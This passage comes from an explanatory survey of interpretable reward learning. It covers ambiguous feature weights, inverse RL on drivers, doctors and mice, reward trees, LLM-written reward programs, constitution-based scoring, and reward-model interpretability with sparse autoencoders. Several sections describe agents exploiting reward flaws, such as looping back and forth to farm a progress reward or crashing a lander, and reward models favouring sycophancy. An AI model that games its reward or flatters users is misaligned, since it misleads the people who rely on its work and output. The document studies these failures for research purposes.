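Suppose that heavy traffic causes both delays and hard braking in the recorded trips, so whenever two routes differ by one hard brake they also differ by two minutes. The difference in reward per brake is then twice the weight on a minute plus the weight on a brake, or −1.4 for this driver. Any other weights with the same total fit the driver's choices equally well, but they disagree about a quiet road that takes five minutes longer and avoids one hard brake:

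| Weight per minute | Weight per hard brake | Apparent attitude | Gain from taking the quiet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1 | A hard brake is as bad as five minutes | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0 | Braking doesn't matter | −3.5 |
| 0 | −1.4 | Time doesn't matter | 1.4 |
| −1 | 0.6 | Hard braking is enjoyable | −5.6 |

More trips through heavy traffic wouldn't help. The analyst needs trips where delay and braking don't go together.

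A Bayesian method shows this ambiguity because it returns a probability distribution over the weights (the *posterior*) instead of one best fit. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After many trips through traffic, nearly all the probability lies along the line where the total is −1.4. The weight on braking has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.89, which leaves a 38% chance that the driver likes hard braking. The weight on time has a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Plotting the two weights together shows a narrow ridge, which separate error bars would hide. The ridge means that the data determine the total but hardly constrain how it splits between the weights.

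The most probable point on the ridge is misleading. Its weights, −0.56 and −0.28, imply that avoiding a hard brake is worth half a minute, a tenth of the true figure. This rate comes entirely from the prior. If the analyst had recorded time in hours and kept the same prior, the most probable weights would have the driver accepting 30 extra hours to avoid one hard brake. A penalty on the squares of the weights causes the same problem.

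Another way to separate the features is to ask people which ones mattered, much as Hwang and colleagues asked for reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats every feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to the choice. It then adds copies of the comparison with the irrelevant features swapped between the two options. For example, suppose the driver prefers a 20-minute trip with one hard brake to a 24-minute trip with three, and gives braking as the reason. The method adds a preference for 24 minutes with one brake over 20 minutes with three. This is evidence against any weights under which avoiding two hard brakes is worth less than saving four minutes. In a user study, the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. But the added preference may be wrong, because the driver never made that choice and someone who cares about both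 features may mention only one.

### Recovered weights for drivers, doctors and mice

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imitated driving styles using a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It repeats these steps until the margin is small, at which point the final policy has nearly the same discounted feature totals as the demonstrator. Because the reward is a weighted sum, two policies with equal totals have equal returns whatever the weights, so the imitation succeeds even if the algorithm never finds the demonstrator's weights.

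One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where the car was faster than the other traffic. The algorithm produced these weights:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
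| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Off-road right, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them. The collision weights are negative for the two careful styles, clearly positive for the two aggressive ones, and close to zero for the driver who ignores other cars.

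Interpreting the individual weights is riskier. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions across the road, so adding the same number to all five position weights wouldn't change how the reward ranks policies. The algorithm produces position weights that add up to zero, so the positive weight on the left lane in the first row means only that the lane is better than the average of the five positions, not that the driver likes it. In the last row, the right lane has a much lower weight than the left, but this driver never left the middle lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence about which is worse. The difference comes from the policies that the algorithm happened to try earlier.

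The relative sizes of the weights are also odd. The first row penalizes one time step of collision as much as 3.2 steps in the middle lane rather than the right lane, or about a third of a second at ten steps per second. But the published weights leave out nine other features for the distance to the nearest car. These may add to the penalty for approaching a collision, and a weight can't be interpreted properly without the weights on related features.

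The ratios between the 22 weights in Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers are also exchange rates. Dividing the weight on a left turn by the weight on a mile of motorway gives the number of motorway miles a driver would accept to avoid the turn. These rates are uncertain because, when features tend to occur together on real roads, weight can shift from one to another without changing the predicted routes much.

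In medicine, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, used features that describe what a doctor could expect from each treatment. For a cancer patient with history h, the reward for treatment a is

R(h, a) = w₁ E[tumour volume after a | h] + w₂ E[side effects after a | h]

A doctor who wants less of both features has a negative weight on each. Bica and colleagues interpret a larger negative weight on tumour volume as a sign of more aggressive treatment. This works only if the two features have comparable scales. Measuring the tumour in cubic millimetres instead of cubic centimetres would divide its weight by a thousand and make the same doctor look less aggressive.

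Their method also has to estimate from records what would have happened under treatments the patient didn't receive. It assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records don't show how sick they were, the drug will seem to make patients worse. The fitted weights may then suggest that doctors don't mind making patients worse. The researchers claim only that the weights describe how doctors effectively behave, not that doctors calculate these expectations.

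Animals can't explain their choices, but researchers can compare an inferred reward with brain activity. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice freely exploring an arena and compared them with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine level was around 0.3. This is notable for a method that used only behaviour, but it means the inferred reward accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine.

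An animal's reward weights may change over time. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives within a trial. The inferred rewards also changed as mice learned a labyrinth. One set of weights fitted to such behaviour would average over the objectives and might describe none of them.

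### Reward trees

A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "get close to the other aircraft, but only above a safe altitude", unless the designer adds that combination as a feature. A decision tree can find such rules for itself. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf gives one reward to every state that reaches it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn the tree from preferences in four stages:

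1. Estimate a score for each whole trajectory from the comparisons, with a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Divide each trajectory's score equally among its steps, and set each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it.
3. Repeatedly split a leaf in two, choosing the input and threshold that leave the least variation within the leaves.
4. Merge leaves again in reverse order, and keep the tree with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty on the number of leaves.

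For example, suppose two ten-step trajectories have scores of 10 and 0, so each step counts as 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If a leaf for "near the goal" contains six steps from the first and two from the second, its reward is 6/8, or 0.75. The leaf for all other states contains the remaining four and eight steps, so its reward is 4/12, or 0.33. Every step of a good trajectory gets equal credit, whether or not it contributed to the result, so anything that usually accompanies success earns a reward.

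Bewley and Lecue diagnosed a failure by reading a reward tree they had learned from 62 people's preferences about a simulated car that should drive to a goal. Agents trained on the tree drove to the goal in some episodes, but in others they made no move towards it and stayed near the horizontal line on which they had started. The first two splits were sensible, with the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. Further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful trajectories in the data had a goal on the right and went straight along the corridor.

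In another task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. The tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third of the maze, because most recorded trajectories that got that far went on to the food. Agents trained on the tree had no incentive to reach the food. Both faults are examples of the causal confusion described earlier. Here the researchers could see the faulty rules and use them to fix the data.

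In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found that using a readable reward reduced performance moderately. They changed the third stage so that each new split corrects as many wrongly predicted preferences as possible, then trained agents on three aircraft-flying tasks, using 1,000 simulated preferences and trees of about 20 leaves. The figures below show how much less true return these agents earned than an agent trained on the true reward, as a share of the gap between that agent and a random one. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

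| Task | Neural network | Tree with the new splitting rule | Tree with the old splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −3% | 4% | 13% |
| Land | 1% | 5% | 6% |

On the formation and landing tasks, the new trees predicted the direction of preferences better than the networks did, but agents trained on the trees did worse. The true reward for formation flying is a simple weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate with steps. An agent gets no extra reward for improving its position within a step, which may explain why trees did worst on that task. The gap was smaller for the two tasks with more complicated true rewards, but Bewley and colleagues caution that this trend needs further testing.

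They also examined the best tree for the chasing task, which had 17 leaves. It had learned the true reward's heavy penalty below an altitude of 50, and agents broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It hadn't learned that the ideal distance was 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward to a state far from the other aircraft because the leaf contained only one time step, from an otherwise good flight. The researchers could also trace the low-altitude penalty to the evidence for it, which included 49 comparisons between a flight that went too low and one that didn't. In all 49, the simulated judge preferred the flight that didn't. Despite the tree's faults, agents trained on it slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward.

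Gradient descent can't adjust these trees directly, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves every state in the data in the same leaf. *Differentiable trees* avoid this problem by replacing each yes-or-no test with a probability. For example, suppose a tree gives a reward of 1 if the distance d to the goal is below 5, and 0 otherwise. A differentiable version can give the leaf with reward 1 a weight of 1/(1 + exp(d − 5)), so the reward at a distance of 4 is 0.73 instead of 1. Training can fit all the thresholds and leaf rewards together by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, and the agent gets more reward for each small improvement. But the tree is harder to read because every state belongs partly to every leaf. Converting the tests back to yes or no after training makes the tree readable again but changes the reward, so the designer has to test the converted version separately.

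### Rewards written as code

Code can express more than a small tree, including counting, memory and named functions. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write a reward as a Python program based on demonstrations. The language model sees some expert trajectories and drafts several programs. An evolutionary search then improves them:

1. Score each program by how well its rewards distinguish expert states from other states, using the loss from adversarial IRL.
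2. Choose programs to revise, with better ones exponentially likelier.
3. Show the language model a chosen program and some states that it misjudged, and ask for a corrected version.
4. Keep the best programs, and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

In some experiments, the researchers also repeatedly train an agent on the best program, add its trajectories to the non-expert examples and resume the search. If the agent exploits a mistake in the program, its trajectories provide evidence of that mistake.

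Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks from BabyAI, a gridworld where agents follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, agents trained on GRACE's programs succeeded at least as often as agents trained on the true reward on 16 of them. GAIL, a neural imitation method, never did better than GRACE, even with 2,000 trajectories per task. On one door-opening task, GRACE reached a 100% success rate, compared with 39% for the true reward. The true reward is given only on success, whereas GRACE's programs can also reward progress. But when the agent had to find a key and open the door of the same colour, GRACE reached only 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward.

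The programs separated expert from non-expert states perfectly on all 20 tasks, but some still misrepresented the task. In a task that required swapping two balls between rooms, the search sometimes returned a program that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. A random agent rarely does this, so the mistake doesn't show up in the data. In a task with two doors, the programs often left out the order in which the agent should open them. Someone who knows the task can spot both omissions in the code, and Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant failed trajectory fixes them easily.

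A reader can find another fault in their published program for setting a timer on an Android phone. The program looks for digits in the instruction and assumes one minute if there are none. If the instruction spells out "five minutes", an agent would therefore get the full reward of 100 for entering one minute.

The comments in a reward program can misdescribe the code. In the published reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of the first input. The line is actually a penalty. It adds twice the smaller of 0 and that input, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2. The code also refers to its inputs only by number, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to tell which input is a speed and which is an angle.

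### Rewards built from written principles

For language models, the features can come from a document that describes how the model should behave. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 329 scoring items, each with a definition, a scale and the passage it came from. The items cover behaviours such as overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts and giving overly harsh feedback. Overly soft feedback has its own item, so a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

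The experiments used 89 items on which responses often differed or which the researchers wanted to adjust. The principles define these items, on which a language model scores every response. They also guide the same model when it ranks the responses, given the whole constitution. The researchers then fit one weight per item so that the weighted sum of the scores predicts the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. A developer can read the weights and change them before training.

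When the language model Gemma did the scoring and ranking, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the sycophancy weight with increasingly large penalties and trained all three models on the responses that scored higher under the new rewards. They measured sycophancy as the difference between a model's ratings of the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. This difference fell substantially, including on kinds of text not in the training data.

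The experiment shows that the penalty works. It is weaker evidence that the original reward favoured sycophantic responses overall, because the weight describes the effect of sycophancy with the other 88 scores held fixed. In the driving example, a weight of 0.6 on hard braking fitted the behaviour of a driver who disliked braking hard, because the weight on time was too negative. If sycophantic responses also tend to score badly on honesty, the total reward could still penalise them. Comparing the total reward of responses that differ in sycophancy would show whether it does.

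Changing other weights also mostly had the intended effects. Raising the weights on arguments from one political side moved the models' answers towards that side. Raising the weights on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests.

Leaving information out of the items can also be useful. The researchers altered a growing share of preferences about job recommendations to match gender stereotypes. Models trained with neural reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the weighted sum changed little. One item measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, but no item records which gender benefits, so the weighted sum could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

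The weights in this system are readable, but the sycophancy scores are not, because a language model assigns them. Its errors enter the reward even though the sycophancy term is clearly labelled. Gaebler and colleagues reduce one such error by having the scorer compare the response with a new one, generated from the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This helps because praise is sycophantic only if it depends on what the user wants to hear. Even so, they found that a large penalty could favour the more sycophantic response when the scorer misjudged it.

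### Readable rewards with unforeseen optima

A reader can know exactly what a reward computes and still be surprised by the behaviour that maximises it, because that behaviour also depends on the environment. Consider a one-line program that rewards an agent for getting closer to a goal:

reward = max(0, old distance − new distance)

Under this function, which looks like a reward for progress, an agent that repeatedly steps back and forward earns 1 on every second step forever, while walking six squares to the goal earns 6 and ends the episode. Without the "max", stepping back would lose as much as stepping forward earns, so the loop would earn nothing overall.

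The same kind of surprise occurred when Bewley and Lecue trained a tree for a simulated moon lander on one person's preferences. The tree gave a high reward for being near the ground but had no rule about speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the agent's training, the person saw the behaviour the reward encouraged and could mark it down. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the lander touched down softly.

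Missing features also distort the weights on the features that remain. Suppose the driver from the earlier example takes longer routes to avoid an ugly industrial road, but the data don't record scenery. The detours will then lower the fitted weight on time, and the driver will seem more patient than they are. Abbeel and Ng proved that a policy trained by their method loses only a little return if the features almost capture the true reward. Their proof covers the policy's performance in the environment where it learned, but not the interpretation of the reward weights. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training could also exploit any behaviour that their items leave out. Their own experiments apply little pressure of this kind, because they train the model to imitate the best response from a fixed set.

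### What readability costs

How much performance is lost by using a readable reward depends on how well its form suits the objective. Trees did slightly to moderately worse than networks in the aircraft tasks, and the gap generally narrowed when the researchers reduced the data or added errors to the preferences. GRACE's programs outperformed a neural method on small grids despite using far fewer demonstrations. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with many joints, agents trained on GRACE's programs scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers. They also expect code to do badly when the reward depends on images, because it is hard to write a program that recognises, for example, a cat.

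The reward built from principles has no true reward to be compared with, so Gaebler and colleagues measured its agreement with five neural reward models. When Gemma or Qwen did the scoring, it agreed with the neural models about as well as they agreed with one another on requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety. Agreement was lower with GPT-OSS (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45) and on the other tasks. Some of the disagreement may be an advantage, since neural reward models can reward sycophancy.

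The comparisons with a true reward probably underestimate how much a short readable reward leaves out for harder objectives. The true rewards for the aircraft, the grids and the simulated robots are all formulas or programs that someone wrote by hand, so a short readable version is certain to exist. People turn to reward learning mainly when they can't write the objective down, and a short version of such an objective may leave out much more.

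## Looking inside the reward models of language models

The small final layer of a language-model reward model only multiplies and adds to produce the score, so an analyst can divide any score exactly among the parts of the network that contributed to it. Rewriting a response to see how its score changes can't give this exact breakdown. It is harder to work out what each part means and whether it matters, because the network can't be read like a tree or a short program.

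### How a score divides into parts

At each token, the network represents the text as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models the list has 4,096 entries. The reward model takes the state h at the last token, after the last layer, and computes

r = w·h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The list w is called the *reward direction* because moving h along it raises the score, while moving h at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged.

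The state itself is a sum. It starts as e, the representation of the last token alone, and each layer l adds two terms to it. The attention term aₗ brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term mₗ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. So

h = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each term by w and then adding, which gives the split:

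r = w·e + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Suppose the state has two entries, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. The token starts at (0.5, 0.5), attention adds (1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 1.5), so h is (1.5, 2) and the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The starting state, attention and the MLP contribute 0.5, 2 and −1.5 to the score, which also add up to 1. When an analyst compares two responses to the same prompt, b cancels, so it doesn't matter that the preference data never determined it.

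Most models normalise the state just before the last multiplication, which complicates splitting the score into contributions. Llama models divide every entry by the typical size of the entries, then rescale each one by a fixed factor. For a given response the divisor is a single known number, so an analyst can apply it to every contribution and the split stays exact. But the divisor depends on all the parts together, so removing one part also changes the contributions of the others. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) leaves out the normalisation when computing contributions, which makes them slightly inconsistent with the actual score.

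### Large contributions and causal effects

Nadaf applied the split to two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better response the higher score. Each model has 32 layers, so 64 attention and MLP parts to compare. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the three most frequent large contributors always came from the last four layers. Nadaf also multiplied w by the state after each layer, with similar results. The gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM.

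To test whether the late layers determine the score, Nadaf ran each model on a preferred response, replaced one part's output with its output on the rejected response, and let the rest of the network recompute. The change in score measures that part's causal effect. If the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effects, the rank correlation between contribution and effect would be close to 1.

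| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), while the first two MLPs (30.3 and 11.5) and the first attention part (6.1) had the largest effects.

The two measures can disagree because a contribution counts only what a part adds directly along w. Suppose an early part detects insults and records them in a direction at right angles to w, and a late part reads this record and adds −3 along w. The early part's contribution is 0 and the late part's is −3. But if an analyst replaces the early part's output with its output from a polite response, the record disappears, the late part adds nothing, and the score rises by 3. Conversely, a part with a large contribution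 may have little effect if later parts make up for its absence, which is how Nadaf explains the near-zero effects of the late MLPs.

That explanation doesn't work for the last MLP, because nothing comes after it except the normalisation. Swapping its output at the last token should change the unnormalised score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Another possible explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own output, and swapping the last MLP can't change the score. In the early layers, the same procedure gives many tokens the outputs of unrelated words in the same position. This may be why one swap changed the score by 30, when the scores in helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 on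 average. A change that large suggests that the swap disrupted the network instead of isolating one part's role.

The experiment also used only one preference pair per dimension, so each mean in the table averages three correlations. The six results show that a large contribution need not mean a large effect, which also follows from the algebra, but they are too few to establish how the two usually relate. The ArmoRM results involve a further approximation because the library uses a single average reward direction, while the model's real direction changes with the prompt.

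### Nineteen named objectives

That changing direction comes from ArmoRM's design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave the model 19 outputs instead of one, each with its own weights, so that rᵢ = wᵢ·h. They fitted these weights by linear regression to ratings from eight datasets, without changing the rest of the network. The objectives include helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability. A second network, the gate, receives only the prompt and produces 19 weights gᵢ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

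R = Σᵢ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity)

Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score from each. They choose each λᵢ so that the adjusted objective has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then train the gate on preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose only safety and helpfulness matter and the verbosity terms are zero. Response A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the prompt asks about mixing household chemicals, the gate might assign a weight of 0.7 to safety and 0.3 to helpfulness, and A scores higher overall, 0.69 to 0.48. If the prompt is a maths problem and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, B scores higher, 0.84 to 0.27. The gate's weights are constant for any one prompt, so the score is still a weighted sum, and an analyst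 can state exactly how much each objective contributed to the gap between two responses.

The design also improved accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, above the 83.6 of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model that supplied its network and just below the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

A label such as "honesty" means only that Wang and colleagues fitted the output to ratings with that name. GPT-4 produced the honesty ratings, so if it tended to rate confident wording as honest, the output will also be higher for confident wording. The model has two separate helpfulness objectives because GPT-4 rated one dataset and 200 people in the United States rated another, under different instructions. Each response had ratings only from its own dataset, so the code-readability score of a poem is an extrapolation, but the gate can still give that score some weight.

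When two objectives rise and fall together, the gate's weights on them are as ambiguous as the driver's weights on delay and braking. The verbosity correction holds on average over one dataset, so the model may still reward length on particular kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model picks the better response but didn't test whether the labels describe what the outputs respond to.

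Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, make some labels more certain by computing features outside the network. They give the reward model the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and the response's similarity to the prompt. The feature labeled "length" therefore does measure length, but the reward also includes a term for the network's own representation of the text, which can encode length too. So the weight on the length feature doesn't capture all of length's influence on the score.

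### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

An analyst can also look for meaningful directions in the hidden state. Nadaf did this for six concepts chosen in advance, by comparing the states for contrasting texts. In Skywork, all six directions pointed partly along the reward direction, with cosines from 0.245 to 0.340. They included both "confidence" and "hedging", which are opposites. "Verbosity" had a cosine of 0.323, although longer responses scored lower in a test with three pairs. Each unit of a concept's direction added to the state raised the score by 2.8 to 3.0 times that direction's cosine. Near the output, the formula for the score guarantees this proportionality for any direction, so the result is not evidence that the directions are named correctly. The six directions may share something else, such as general fluency.

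A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of concepts. The analysis takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the hidden state h for each.
2. Train an encoder that turns h into a long list of activations fᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the state as ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, c is a constant, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible.
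3. Multiply each direction by the reward direction. The result, w·dᵢ, is the reward per unit of activation.
4. Collect texts that strongly activate each feature and have a language model describe what they share.

Substituting the rebuilt state into the formula for the score gives

r = Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·c + b + w·(h − ĥ)

If a response activates a feature for polite closings at 2 and one for harmful instructions at 1.5, with rewards per unit of 0.3 and −2, the features contribute 0.6 and −3 to the score. The last term is the part of the score that the features don't account for. It can be large even when the SAE reconstructs the state well, because training reduces the overall size of the error rather than its effect on the reward. If w has length 10, an error of length 0.3 can change the score by up to 3. The formula also applies only when the SAE describes the final state. If it describes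 an earlier layer, w·dᵢ leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature.

### Building the reward from SAE features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove both problems by making the features part of the reward model. Their model, SARM, cuts a Llama model off halfway through its layers, inserts an SAE's encoder there, and computes the reward directly from the activations:

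r = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

No decoder is involved, so there is no missing term, and no later layers can change the result. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model, the encoder has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any response. Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE on ordinary web text, using the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences rather than single words. They then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it, together with the weights wᵢ, on about 80,000 preference comparisons. Training the layers below can change which text a feature responds to, so they labelled the features afterwards, using GPT-4o to write the descriptions.

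Some of the labels and weights look sensible. "Calculations and programming" has a weight of 0.00080 and "ethical considerations" 0.00071, while "derogatory and offensive" has −0.00083 and "harmful actions and advice" −0.00088. The example texts match their labels less well. One text that activates "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask further questions, and one that activates "derogatory and offensive" advises living frugally and using aliases. The "ethical considerations" feature might instead respond to the polite endings that often follow a refusal.

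Zhang and colleagues also tested whether editing a weight has a predictable effect. They picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Since changing a weight can't affect a response in which the feature is inactive, this result shows that the feature was rarely active in the other responses, or too weakly to matter. It doesn't show whether the feature responds to safety itself or to a phrase that safe responses tend to contain.

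On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the larger SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a standard Skywork reward model, 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as the judge, and 66.5 for ArmoRM. The score fell to 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, and it was 71.5 with an SAE trained on all tokens. Training the SAE improves accuracy, but these results don't show that people can understand its features.

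SparseRM, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, shows why accuracy and readability need separate tests. The method takes a published SAE for an existing language model and counts how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected responses. It keeps the 128 features that most favour each side, computes the dot product of the hidden state with each of their 256 directions, and feeds the results to a small neural network that outputs the score. Only this network needs training, so the method trains less than 1% as many parameters as a conventional reward model. The researchers compared four kinds of input to the small network, measuring the percentage of comparisons it predicted correctly:

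| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within three percentage points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on choosing meaningful features. When Liu and colleagues used each reward to filter training data for a language model, the selected directions did better than the whole hidden state, producing models that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher on the three tasks. They attribute this to the directions changing less between the original data and text that the model generates.

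The dot products are also harder to interpret than the activations they replace. Suppose two features have directions of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. If a response activates only the second feature, at strength 4, its dot product with the first direction is still 2. Labeling that dot product using texts that activate the first feature would then be misleading. The small network can also combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways, so no single weight gives a feature's effect on the score.

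### Features of the preference data

An analyst can apply an SAE to the preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert both responses in a comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. They train an SAE on these differences with only 32 features, about four of which are active per pair. A language model describes each feature from five examples. A second model applies the description to 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers discard any feature whose activations don't correlate significantly with the second model's judgements. Few of the other methods in this section test their labels on new examples.

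Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. These are some of the effects, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public chatbot site | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
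| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 |

Developers who mix such datasets may be training one reward model on contradictory preferences. A dataset also contains no information about whether people prefer refusals if, in every pair, both responses are refusals or neither is. Movva and colleagues can check for this before paying anyone to compare the responses.

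To measure how much the features capture, the researchers used them to predict people's choices. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features reached 0.672 on average and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed maths and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

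Some evidence suggests that the features match people's reasons. In one dataset, annotators wrote down why they chose a response. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched 60.4% of these explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

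Movva and colleagues note that the effects are still correlations. LMArena users may vote against refusals because of the refusal itself or because refusals are unhelpful in other ways. This matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, since a model can learn a feature that didn't cause anyone's choice. When the researchers used the anti-refusal feature to find and relabel harmful examples in LMArena, a model's safety results on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss of overall performance.

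### Scoring every one-word answer

Preference data are not the only influence on a reward model, so some of its preferences may be impossible to find in the data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for preferences in the finished models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Google's Gemma 2, more than anyone could test by hand. Scoring every two-token answer would take 65 billion scores for a Gemma model.

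In one small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.6, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest scores, around −9.5, went to slurs, "Hitler" and words for violent crimes, but "pathologist" and "blacks" were also near the bottom, at −9.25. Across the ten models, Christian and colleagues found systematically low scores for references to some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training against harmful responses may have caused this. Such words may appear mainly in offensive responses that people rejected, much as redness accompanied size in the toy-box example.

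The reward models also overvalued common tokens, and they differed widely even when they were trained in similar ways. Two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy may therefore push a language model towards different answers.

Single tokens are unusual input for a model trained on full responses, so a low score for one word doesn't prove that the model penalises that word in a sentence. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens, though the gradient-guided search they used to find these answers doesn't cover every possible answer.

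### Values inherited from the base model

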